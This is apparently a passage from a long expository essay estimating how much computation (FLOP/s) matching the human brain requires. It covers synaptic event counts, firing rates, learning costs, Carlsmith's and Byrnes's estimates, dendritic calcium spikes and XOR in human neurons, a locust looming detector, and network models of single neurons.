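Lennie estimated that neurons in the cortex fire at an average rate of 0.16 Hz. When he set every uncertain value to lower the estimated energy per spike, he got 0.94 Hz. An average of 1.8 Hz in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 Hz would take more than the whole body uses.

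Lennie's calculation is better evidence about the average than electrode recordings because it covers silent cells as well as active ones. But it depends on an estimate of the energy a spike uses, and it applies only to the cortex. Attwell and Laughlin's 2001 energy budget for grey matter, based on rodents, assumed an average rate of 4 Hz. Still, Lennie's estimate would have to be too low by one or two orders of magnitude for the human average to be 10 Hz, and 100 Hz seems ruled out.

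Carlsmith multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz to get 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a summary of published estimates by the research group AI Impacts, includes the group's own estimate of 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections used per second, based on 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and a rate of 0.1 to 2 Hz. The top of Carlsmith's range is probably less likely than the middle, because it combines the most synapses with the highest rate. A spike that reaches 10,000 synapses uses more energy than one that reaches 1,000, so the brain might not have enough energy to combine that many synapses with such a high rate.

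### What one event costs

The simplest model of a synaptic event is a single addition. When a spike arrives, the program adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes 1 FLOP. A unit in an artificial neural network also multiplies each input by its weight, but a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program would only be multiplying by 1 or 0 and can skip that step. An artificial unit's inputs correspond more closely to firing rates, which do need multiplying. But a neuron takes several spikes to convey a rate, so the multiplication and addition would still average fewer than two operations per spike.

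This leaves out chance. The probability that a spike releases neurotransmitter can be below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others. Many network models ignore this randomness. A program could imitate it by drawing a random number for each event, which Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, expected to take little computation. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter was less sure, and told Carlsmith that the brain might control neurotransmitter release in ways that are harder to compute.

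A more expensive omission is the way the current at a synapse changes over time. The channels open quickly and then close over several milliseconds or longer, so the effect of a spike is a pulse with a shape, and it can matter whether two pulses overlap. A common approximation is a current that jumps by the weight w when the spike arrives and then decays:

I(t) = w e^(−t/τₛ)

where τₛ is the time constant of the synapse. Sarpeshkar, in an estimate from 2010, allowed 40 FLOPs per event for a response that lasts 20 ms. Carlsmith wasn't certain what exactly these 40 operations were, but a program that followed the response in 20 steps of 1 ms, with two operations at each step, would need the same number.

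If many of a neuron's synapses have the same time constant, the program can do less computation by keeping one running total of their currents, because decaying currents of this kind add up. At each time-step it multiplies the total by a constant (0.905 for steps of 1 ms and a τₛ of 10 ms), and whenever a spike arrives it adds that synapse's weight. Each spike arriving at a synapse then takes 1 FLOP again. The multiplications add 1,000 FLOP/s for each neuron, or about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the brain, however many synapses there are. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could probably summarise these currents easily or leave them out.

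The shortcut fails when the current at one synapse depends on conditions around it. NMDA receptors are the main example, since their current depends on the local voltage in the dendrite. A model may then have to treat synapses in different places separately. Carlsmith chose his upper figure of 100 FLOPs per event to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave room for possible omissions, and did not derive it from a particular model of a synapse.

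### How precise the numbers have to be

Computer chips can do many more operations a second on numbers with fewer digits. A standard floating-point number takes up 32 bits and a half-precision number takes up 16, but synapses seem to need fewer bits than either.

In the best-known measurement, Bartol and colleagues (2015) inferred the strengths of synapses from their sizes and concluded that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths (2^4.7 ≈ 26). They used a fairly lenient standard for distinguishing strengths, under which an ideal observer could tell whether a signal was above or below a threshold 69% of the time. A stricter standard would give fewer strengths.

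Other evidence that Carlsmith collected is mixed. Some experiments suggest that a synapse may have as few as two distinguishable strengths (1 bit), while others have found strengths that change by small degrees in both directions. Theoretical models of memory in networks often give about 1 bit per synapse or less. The neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough for all of this, so he uses them in his figures for synapses. The lower precision makes the hardware cheaper but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

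Precision matters more for memory. At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would hold roughly 60 to 600 terabytes.

### The sum, and why older estimates came out higher

The ranges for the three factors now give the following results:

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 Hz × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 Hz × 100 FLOPs = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 10,000. The number of synapses and the firing rate each account for a factor of ten, and the amount of computation per event accounts for a factor of a hundred. Better measurements of the brain could therefore narrow the range considerably, but at least half of it, in orders of magnitude, comes from not knowing which model is good enough.

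The estimate also counts no computation at a synapse while no spike is arriving. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would perform 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, a thousand times the number of spikes arriving at synapses at a firing rate of 1 Hz.

Many people have made this kind of calculation, including the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the chip designer Carver Mead, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark, Kurzweil and Sarpeshkar. Most of them assumed higher firing rates. The table uses their inputs, as quoted by Carlsmith, and shows what each estimate would be at a firing rate of 1 Hz.

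| Estimate | Synapses | Assumed rate | Events per second | Events per second at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | 10¹⁵ | 10 Hz | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| Mead (1990) | 10¹⁶ | 10 Hz | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁶ |
| Sarpeshkar (1997) | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 7.5 Hz | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 Hz | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10¹⁴ | 200 Hz | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Tegmark (2017) | 10¹⁵ | 1 Hz | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

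(Mead himself gave 10¹⁶ operations a second, which doesn't match his own inputs, so one of his numbers is probably a slip. Bostrom counted 5 bits for each signal and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations.)

At 1 Hz, Bostrom's count falls by a factor of 100 and Kurzweil's by a factor of 200. All the counts except Mead's then lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and the remaining differences come from the number of synapses. This agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, because all six counts use the same method and would all be wrong if a synaptic event is the wrong thing to count.

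The choice of what to count can change an estimate much more than the choice of firing rate. In 2005 Kurzweil published a higher figure of 10¹⁹ calculations a second, which allowed 1,000 calculations per event for interactions within dendrites. AI Impacts lists estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, including estimates for far more detailed simulations, though it says some of the figures don't look credible.

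### The cost of learning

The count so far is based on fixed synaptic weights. In a living brain these weights change with experience, and a machine that matches the brain must be able to learn too. The question here is how much computation it takes to adjust the synapses while the brain runs, which is separate from the total over a childhood.

The simplest models are Hebbian rules, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a synapse changes according to the activity on its two sides. A basic version is

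Δw = η x y

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y that of the receiving neuron, and η a constant that sets the speed of learning. The rule takes two multiplications, plus an addition to update the weight. Some versions also multiply by a reward or error signal. Carlsmith estimates 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. If a synaptic event takes 1 FLOP, learning would bring the total to 4–6 FLOPs per event, or 4–6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a brain with 10¹⁴ events a second.

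Most artificial networks instead learn by gradient descent. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then shifts all the weights in the direction that reduces it. This requires sending error signals backwards through the network, which takes about as much computation as running it forwards, so a network that learns this way needs about twice as much computation as a static one. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does anything similar, but three of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured an estimate of about twice the static figure.

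One learning method that needs little computation is to make random changes and keep those that lead to a reward, but it becomes slow in large networks. The neuroscientist Blake Richards thinks that people learn from less data than it would need. At the other extreme, second-order methods also take account of how quickly the slope of the error changes, and the computation they need grows much faster than the number of synapses. Christiano considered it extremely implausible that the brain uses such a method, and Carlsmith found nobody who argued that it does.

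A more complex model of the synapse is a more serious reason to raise the estimate. If a synapse stores only one number, new experiences soon overwrite old ones when that number changes easily, but the synapse learns little when it changes slowly. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a synapse with several linked variables, some fast and some slow, so that it can respond quickly and still keep a long record. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this would take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with one number. In 2018 Kaplanis and colleagues tried the idea in artificial learning systems. They added 30 variables per synapse, and the programs took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. The programs also became less likely to forget earlier tasks, which is some evidence that the added complexity is useful.

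Many of the changes involved in learning are too rare to add much to the brain's total computation. In adult mice, 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small protrusions that receive many of the excitatory inputs, disappear and form over two weeks. If 5% of 10¹⁴ human synapses were replaced at that pace, about 4 million would be replaced each second. Even at a million FLOPs per replacement, the total would be 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than the lowest estimate for synaptic events.

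Even if lasting changes at synapses come slowly, a model would have to track when neurons fire to within a few milliseconds, because some synapses strengthen or weaken according to whether one neuron fired just before or just after another. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might also tune its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. If it does, multiplying the estimate for synaptic events by two or even thirty would still leave out most of the computation.

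Energy use gives a rough check on how much computation learning adds. By Lennie's figures, more than half of the cortex's energy goes to maintaining resting voltages, producing spikes and restoring the ions that spikes displace. Less than half is left for learning and everything else, so if computation were proportional to energy, learning would less than double the total. But some processes use very little energy and take a lot of computation to simulate, so learning could still add much more.

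Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per event for learning, the same as for the event itself, and calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in this kind of estimate. He doesn't think that not knowing how the brain learns is a reason to expect a high number.

### Carlsmith's range and probabilities

A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update each neuron's voltage every millisecond, while a synapse receives a spike only about once a second. Firing can therefore take about as much computation as signals at synapses. Carlsmith allows 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for firing, depending on the model of the neuron. He assumes that other signals in the brain, such as those between glial cells, add little to the total.

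His ranges for synaptic events, learning and firing are thus roughly the same as his overall estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Adding three equal ranges would strictly give 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but he regards that as false precision. The three ranges match partly because he did not derive them independently. He started from 1 FLOP per event and noticed that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover most of the complications.

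He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough for a computer with the right software to match the human brain's performance on tasks. He thinks it unlikely (below 10%) that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. His median estimate for running one particular type of brain model is also about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

These probabilities express Carlsmith's confidence, and he did not calculate them with a formula. The figure of 10¹⁵ is in the middle of his range, counted in powers of ten, while 10²¹ comes mainly from arguments about how much computation the brain's energy supply allows. He gave less weight to estimates based on AI systems that do some of the same things as parts of the brain. The experts he spoke to disagreed with one another, and he warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

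Within the range, he found the reasons to go lower stronger than those to go higher. One reason to go lower comes from the V100 check mentioned earlier. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle would give 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. Counting synaptic events could also give a figure that is much too high if synapses play the same role in the brain's computation as transistors do in the chip's.

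Recordings from groups of neurons suggest the same thing. In one analysis, about ten variables were enough to describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. The brain may use many neurons to represent one quantity because single neurons are noisy, and a computer would not need this redundancy. The evidence is limited, though, because laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, which may require only a few variables.

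Neither argument establishes how far the estimate should fall. Carlsmith also points out that the mistake could go the other way. Someone who doesn't know how a system works can choose a model that leaves out something essential, and then no amount of computation will make the model do what the system does.

### The case for 10¹⁴

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for a lower figure, with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit on what a machine with human-level general intelligence would need. That is close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

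Byrnes's estimate differs from Carlsmith's partly because he puts the number of synaptic events at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ a second, dropping the top of Carlsmith's range. But his main argument is that a programmer doesn't have to copy the brain neuron by neuron. According to one theory, the cortex represents each item by activating a small random subset of a large pool of neurons. A program could give the item a serial number instead. Neurons in the cortex also form closely connected groups of about 100, called minicolumns, and Byrnes expects that a program could replace each group with a single function. A computer can also use methods with many steps in a row, which the brain can't do because neurons are too slow.

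Some critics reply that a graphics card couldn't run even 10¹⁴ events a second. It reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large tables of numbers with few zeros, and most pairs of neurons in the cortex have no synapse between them. A full table for 10¹⁴ synapses would need at least 10¹⁵ entries, nearly all of them zero, and updating it 100 times a second would take at least 10¹⁷ operations a second. The card's memory is also too slow. If each event requires the card to fetch one byte, it must read 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 can read about 10¹². These are good reasons not to expect a copy of the brain to run on one card, but Byrnes isn't proposing a copy. The objections also concern memory and chip design, which are deliberately left out of estimates in FLOP/s.

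Another critic multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates a second, and got 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Nearly all of the gap comes from the number of updates. With one event a second at each connection, the same calculation gives 6.8 × 10¹³, which is within Byrnes's limit.

A more difficult objection for Byrnes is that the brain's huge number of synapses may be useful in itself. A compact program can be slow. Some compressed representations of a three-dimensional scene, for instance, take up little memory, but the computer must use every stored number to calculate a single point. A larger representation with many unused parts can give the same answer in far fewer operations. Large networks may also learn from fewer examples than small ones. If the brain has so many synapses for reasons like these, a program without them might need more operations, or more data,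 than Byrnes allows.

Byrnes doubts this makes much difference, but he can't yet test it by writing the compact program, because nobody knows what a minicolumn computes.

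## Dendrites: recordings of computation inside single neurons

Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs per synaptic event allows for possible complications, many of them in the dendrites. One addition per event may be enough if a dendrite only carries current to the soma, but if it first combines its inputs in more complicated ways, a program may have to imitate that too.

Most of the evidence comes from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. A pyramidal neuron has short basal dendrites around its soma and a long apical dendrite that rises towards the surface of the brain and ends in a tuft of thin branches. Most of the experiments use cells from layer 2/3 or layer 5 of the cortex, counting from the surface down.

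### From passive cables to bursts

Inhibition on a passive branch can multiply an input, as in the earlier example, and excitatory inputs on a passive branch interact too. The current through an excitatory synapse is proportional to the gap between the local voltage and about 0 mV, so the first input to arrive leaves a smaller gap for its neighbours. If a dendrite rests at −75 mV, the steady rise in local voltage is

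ΔV = 75g / (g + G)

where g is the conductance of the active synapses (how easily they let current through) and G is the conductance of the resting membrane. A group of synapses with g = 0.5G raises the voltage by 25 mV. Two such groups in the same place raise it by 37.5 mV instead of 50. On separate branches they would hardly interfere with each other, so their effects at the soma would come closer to a sum.

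NMDA receptors work in the opposite direction. At rest, magnesium ions block their channels, and a rise in voltage drives the ions out. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a common formula for the unblocked fraction:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.077V) / 3.57)

with V in millivolts and magnesium at 1 millimole per litre. The formula gives 1% at −75 mV, 14% at −40 mV and 43% at −20 mV. If enough nearby synapses are active, the voltage rises, more channels unblock, and the extra current raises the voltage further. This runaway process is an NMDA spike. It stays within a stretch of dendrite, because the channels also need neurotransmitter to open.

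Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues found that human layer 2/3 neurons can also produce NMDA spikes, but less readily than rodent ones (*High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation*, 2022). They attribute the difference to human dendrites being wider.

Dendrites also contain sodium and calcium channels that open when the voltage rises, whether or not neurotransmitter is present. Sodium channels produce fast spikes like those in the axon, but the dendritic spikes often die out before they reach the soma. Calcium channels produce slower spikes. In the apical dendrites of rodent layer 5 neurons, a calcium spike can keep the voltage raised in a long plateau.

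The plateau allows a layer 5 neuron to respond to a coincidence. When the neuron fires, the spike also travels back up into the dendrites. By itself, this spike may do little in the distant dendrites, and a moderate input to the tuft may do little at the soma. If the two coincide, their combined voltage can trigger a calcium spike, which sends current down to the soma and makes the neuron fire a rapid burst. The neuroscientist Matthew Larkum proposed that cells use this to combine signals from the senses with signals from higher areas of the cortex. *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* (2017) casts doubt on this, reporting that in an experiment on mice the two signals arrived too far apart for the mechanism to work.

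In some neurons, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, spikes spread back into the dendrites only passively. *Dendritic excitation–inhibition balance shapes cerebellar output during motor behaviour* (2016) describes recordings from the dendrites of 19 Purkinje cells in 17 mice. More than about 80 micrometres from the soma, the spikes had shrunk to less than 3 mV.

### Calcium spikes in human dendrites

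Nearly everything known about active dendrites came from rodents until two groups attached electrodes to human dendrites. One of these studies, *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020), used tissue that surgeons had removed from 27 people with epilepsy and 3 with brain tumours. The researchers cut the tissue into slices about a third of a millimetre thick, kept the slices alive, and placed one electrode on a neuron's soma and another on its apical dendrite.

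A steady voltage shrank by 63% over every 195 micrometres of dendrite on its way to the soma. The somas lay about 850 micrometres below the surface on average, so an unaided signal from the top of the dendrite would reach the soma at about 1% of its original size.

But the dendrites also produced spikes, about 44 mV high and 4.4 ms wide. A drug that blocks calcium channels stopped them, while one that blocks sodium channels did not. In 17 of 37 cells, these calcium spikes triggered single spikes at the soma, never bursts. In the other 20, they stayed in the dendrite.

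The unusual part was how the spikes depended on the strength of the input. An ordinary spike has the same height however strong the input is, once it crosses the threshold. These calcium spikes were largest at the threshold and shrank as the current increased. In the 12 dendrites that Gidon and colleagues used to measure this, the height fell roughly as

A = e^(−(s − 1) / 0.39) for s ≥ 1

where s is the input current divided by the threshold current and A is the height relative to the maximum. Below the threshold there is no spike. At twice the threshold current, the spike has about 8% of its full height.

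The effect sometimes changed the neuron's output. In one cell, dendritic currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the soma fire, but weaker and stronger currents did not. In 12 cells, repeated calcium spikes triggered spikes at the soma, and in 4 of these, Gidon and colleagues saw firing decrease as the dendritic current increased. The sample is too small to tell how common this is in the human cortex.

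The slices also came from people who needed brain surgery. The tissue lay outside the seizure focus or tumour, and the same spikes appeared in both epilepsy and tumour patients, so disease is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear whether the spikes are specific to humans. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) states that the corresponding rat neurons lack them, but Gidon and colleagues claimed only that nobody had described them in other mammals. Larkum, who led the work, said that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, according to a news item from ECN, a neuroscience centre in Berlin. In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) also treat species differences as a possibility raised by the new recordings.

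### The exclusive-or problem

The calcium spikes attracted attention because they could let one neuron compute exclusive-or (XOR), a function that is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A single artificial unit cannot do this. Suppose that the unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The four cases of XOR then require:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | What the unit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
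| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive, which contradicts the last row. No choice of weights can therefore satisfy all the conditions, and the same holds for any f that never falls as its input rises.

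The human dendritic response does fall. If each input alone supplies 1.1 times the threshold current, the formula for the calcium spike gives:

| x₁ | x₂ | Input (s) | Height of the calcium spike | Above half height? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.77 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.77 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.05 | no |

This works only if each input on its own supplies between 1 and 1.27 times the threshold current, the range in which the spike stays above half its height.

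Gidon and colleagues recorded how human dendrites responded to injected current, but they demonstrated XOR only in a computer model, not by stimulating two sets of real inputs. The model used the shape of a real neuron. One part of its apical dendrite had a calcium spike that shrank with stronger input, and two groups of 25 excitatory synapses were attached nearby. Each group alone triggered a large spike, but both together triggered a small one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses brought the large spike back, so in this model inhibition could make the dendrite more active. In their scheme the soma computes OR, so the dendrite's XOR result need not appear in the neuron's output.

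Li and colleagues tested the idea with more realistic input, simulating three human layer 2/3 neurons with the same type of calcium spike and sending spikes to each synapse at random times. Strong input to both groups of synapses held the dendrite at a high voltage, where it could not produce full spikes. The high voltage could also spread to the soma and silence it, so that the whole neuron behaved like XOR. In each arrangement they checked with 20 repetitions, the pattern appeared at least 18 times, whether the synapses were close together or spread out. The pattern disappeared when all the synapses received spikes at the same instant, because the voltage fell too soon.

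The simulation makes it less likely that XOR depends on one particular arrangement of synapses, but it is not independent evidence that real neurons compute XOR, because the shrinking calcium spike was built into the model. The results at the soma also used inputs of 10 and 40 spikes a second per synapse, far above the average rates in the cortex, although a group of active neurons can briefly fire that fast. Li and colleagues say experiments on living neurons still have to confirm the mechanism.

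We can't infer much about how much arithmetic a neuron does from its ability to compute XOR. A small network computes XOR with three units, and a single unit could do so if its f rose and then fell as its input increased. Changing f adds a few operations each time the unit runs, while a neuron with 10,000 synapses already needs thousands of additions to sum its inputs. The human recordings are therefore evidence against the standard artificial unit as a description of a neuron, but they don't by themselves justify a much higher estimate in FLOP/s.

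### Dendrites in living animals

Neurons in a slice are alive but receive very little of their normal input, because cutting the slice severs most of the axons from elsewhere in the brain. Experimenters replace that input with injected current or artificial stimulation, which may produce events that are rare in a working brain. Larkum said that information was missing about how the human dendrites "operate when the whole brain is active".

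NMDA spikes occur in living animals. *Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?* (2019) reviews recordings from mice in which visual stimuli triggered NMDA spikes in the tufts of layer 2/3 neurons, and the spikes helped tune the cells to lines of a particular orientation. They appeared in both awake and lightly anaesthetised mice. In another part of the cortex, NMDA spikes reflected the direction in which a whisker moved.

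*Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats* (Moore, Ravassard and colleagues, 2017) reports recordings from dendrites during ordinary behaviour. The team implanted bundles of four fine wires in the brains of nine rats. Such wires normally pick up spikes from nearby somas, but in 25 recordings the signal changed overnight to much larger and broader spikes. Moore and colleagues concluded that glial cells had grown around the wires and sealed a piece of dendrite against them, so that the wires measured the voltage inside the dendrite without piercing it. Some recordings lasted four days.

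During deep sleep, the dendrites fired more than five times as often as the somas of pyramidal neurons. During exploration, the median rates were 12.8 spikes a second in dendrites and 1.99 in somas, a factor of about six, although the paper's summary gives a factor of ten. The dendritic voltage also rose and fell between spikes by several times the height of a spike, and the firing rate followed these slow changes. Moore and colleagues describe this as a hybrid of analogue and digital signals.

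These rates are uncertain. Moore and colleagues call the dendrites "putative" because they inferred what they were recording from the shape of the spikes, the electrical properties of the wires and a computer model. They also compared the dendrites with the somas of other neurons, so the ratio within a single cell is unknown. Only 13% of the wire bundles produced such a recording, and the trapped dendrites may not be typical.

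Even if the rates are right, dendritic spikes would probably not outnumber synaptic events. The model neuron of Gidon and colleagues has 182 sections of dendrite. If each independently produced 12.8 spikes a second, the total would be about 2,300 a second. A layer 2/3 neuron has on the order of 8,000 excitatory synapses, according to *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (2026). If each received one spike a second, the neuron would receive about 8,000 synaptic events a second. Tracking the voltage in every section between spikes could take much more computation, unless a simpler model can predict the neuron's output without tracking those voltages.

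Calcium imaging experiments, in which a dye or protein glows when calcium enters a cell, suggest that dendrites and soma are less independent. *The dendritic engram* (2023) reports that most such studies found activity in the two to be highly correlated during behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Recruits Somata and Apical Dendrites* (2019) describes calcium events in mice that had learned to detect a pole with their whiskers. These events seemed to fill the whole tuft of a layer 5 neuron instead of single branches. If the tuft usually acts as one unit, a model of the neuron needs fewer separate parts.

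Both sets of results could be correct. Calcium imaging is slow and can miss the fast sodium spikes that Moore and colleagues think they recorded. It also misses small changes in voltage and the effects of inhibition, as *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation* (2026) points out. Voltage imaging, which uses molecules whose brightness changes with voltage, could in principle follow an entire dendritic tree. For now, it needs strong light, which bleaches the molecules, and high imaging speeds, which limit how many cells a microscope can record at once.

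The technique has begun to work in the dendrites of awake animals. *Isotonic and minimally invasive optical clearing media for live cell imaging* (2026) describes a liquid that makes living brain tissue more transparent. Researchers used it to detect back-propagating spikes in the dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons in awake mice. These spikes start near the soma, so they show that information flows back into the dendrites, but not that the dendrites compute anything before the neuron fires.

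### Changing dendrites and watching behaviour

In 2016, Takahashi and colleagues carried out the best-known test of whether dendritic activity matters to an animal. They trained mice to lick when they felt a weak movement of a whisker. Some movements were easy to feel, some were too weak to feel, and some were borderline, so that the mice sometimes noticed and sometimes missed the same movement. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* reports that calcium signals in the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons predicted whether a mouse would lick in response to a borderline movement.

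Takahashi and colleagues then changed the dendritic activity with a drug or with light. Suppressing it made the mice less likely to detect the whisker movement, and increasing it made them more likely to. Extra activity also led to false alarms, in which the mice licked although nothing had touched the whisker. *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (2025) reports that bursts at the soma distinguished the recorded trials in which the mouse licked, correctly or not, from those in which it didn't, and reproduces the results in a computer model.

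This is good evidence that activity in apical dendrites affects what a mouse reports. It is weaker evidence that the dendrites perform a complicated computation, because exciting a dendrite also makes its neuron fire more. A point neuron given extra excitatory input would also fire more, and the mouse might respond in the same way. A test of the computation itself would have to change how the inputs combine while keeping the neuron's average firing about the same, which is probably beyond current methods. *Apical amplification* (2021), which proposes that this mechanism underlies conscious perception, describes direct evidence as extremely hard to get, since it would require recording the exchanges between different parts of a single neuron.

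### Do active channels only even out distant inputs?

Some channels in dendrites may make a neuron easier to model. Signals fade as they travel along a dendrite, and the title of *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* indicates that this fading is strong in living animals. Channels that boost distant signals could make up for part of the fading. The soma would then receive something closer to a weighted sum of all the inputs, as in a point neuron.

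Something similar could happen when nearby inputs interfere with each other. In the earlier example, two groups of synapses raised the voltage by 37.5 mV instead of 50 mV. Extra current through NMDA receptors could make up the missing 12.5 mV. The dendrite's complex biophysics would then produce a simple sum, which a program could compute directly.

Simulations by Li and colleagues support the argument, but only under some conditions. Without active calcium channels, synapses with both main types of excitatory receptor produced somewhat less than the sum of their inputs when they all fired together. When the same synapses fired at random times, they produced much more than the sum. Active channels can therefore make a neuron's response closer to a simple sum or further from it, depending on the timing. The calcium spikes in human dendrites that shrink as input increases are harder to fit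 into this account, because a weighted sum with positive weights can't fall when input is added.

Whether dendrites mostly add up their inputs in a working brain depends on how many neighbouring synapses are active together. A rough calculation suggests that random input would seldom be concentrated enough for strong interactions. If 8,000 synapses each receive one spike a second and each effect lasts 50 ms, about 400 synapses are active at any moment. Spread over 182 sections of dendrite, that is about two per section. NMDA spikes would be rare unless related inputs tend to arrive on the same branch at the same time. There is evidence that learning can group synapses this way, but nobody has recorded all the inputs to one neuron during behaviour.

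Without such recordings, researchers have to guess the inputs and simulate the rest. In *Analysis of dendritic input currents during place field dynamics*, Fogel and Ujfalussy (2026) developed a method to trace how much each current in a detailed neuron model contributes to the voltage at the soma. They applied it to place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. The method can show which dendritic events drive a spike in the model, but they note that the contribution of these currents in living animals is not yet fully understood.

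### A locust neuron that multiplies

Complex biophysics can also carry out an operation that takes one line to write down. The lobula giant movement detector is a large neuron in the visual system of the locust. It responds most strongly to objects on a collision course and helps the insect escape. *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* (2010) notes that a multiplication can account for all its known responses. The two quantities are θ, the angle that the object fills in the locust's view, and θ′, the speed at which that angle grows. In the usual version, the angle enters through an exponential:

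firing rate = C θ′ e^(−αθ)

where C and α are constants. As an object approaches, θ′ rises and drives the firing up, until the growing θ in the exponential brings it down again. For an object of half-width l approaching at speed v, the formula puts the peak αl/v before the collision, when θ = 2 arctan(1/α). Take α = 5 and an object 10 centimetres wide. At 2.5 metres per second, the firing peaks 100 ms before the collision. At 5 metres per second, it peaks 50 ms before. In both cases the object fills about 23 degrees at the peak. This agrees with recordings in which the peak came at a constant angle whatever the object's speed.

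A neuron could multiply by adding logarithms. If excitation represents log θ′ and inhibition represents αθ, the voltage represents their difference, and an exponential relation between voltage and firing turns that difference back into a product. *Pre-synaptic Muscarinic Excitation Enhances the Discrimination of Looming Stimuli* (2018) reports that channels in the dendrites and near the place where spikes begin help tune the cell to approaching objects. Simulating all those channels would take many operations, while the formula needs only three multiplications and an exponential.

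The saving is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the neuron receives signals from many small parts of the eye rather than θ and θ′ themselves, and a program would still have to combine those signals. Some of the multiplication may also happen before the signals reach the neuron, as the 2010 paper argues. Rind, Wernitznig and colleagues (2016), in *Two identified looming detectors in the locust*, traced the wiring with an electron microscope and found connections among the input cells that help make the response selective. If those cells do much of the computation, the locust neuron is a poorer example of computation within dendrites, though the operation is just as simple.

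The formula also leaves out the rest of the scene. In *Background optic flow modulates responses of multiple descending interneurons to object motion*, Zhang and Gray (2025) recorded from several neurons at once while tethered locusts watched objects approach against different backgrounds. The background did not change how many neurons responded, but it delayed their peak firing and shortened the rise in firing before the peak. A model that reproduced these effects would need more than θ and θ′, but might still be far simpler than a simulation of every channel.

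## How large an artificial network it takes to imitate one neuron

Recordings from dendrites are evidence that a neuron does more than add up its inputs, but they don't measure how much arithmetic a program would need to produce the same output. To estimate this, some researchers train artificial networks to predict when a neuron will fire. Nobody can record all the inputs to a real neuron, so the training data usually come from a compartmental model, a detailed simulation that divides the cell into many pieces, each with its own voltage.

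### Two layers for a hippocampal neuron

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, simulated a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus and activated dozens of synapses on its apical dendrites at high frequency. They found that a formula of roughly this form could predict its firing rate:

rate = g(a₁s(n₁) + a₂s(n₂) + … + aₖs(nₖ))

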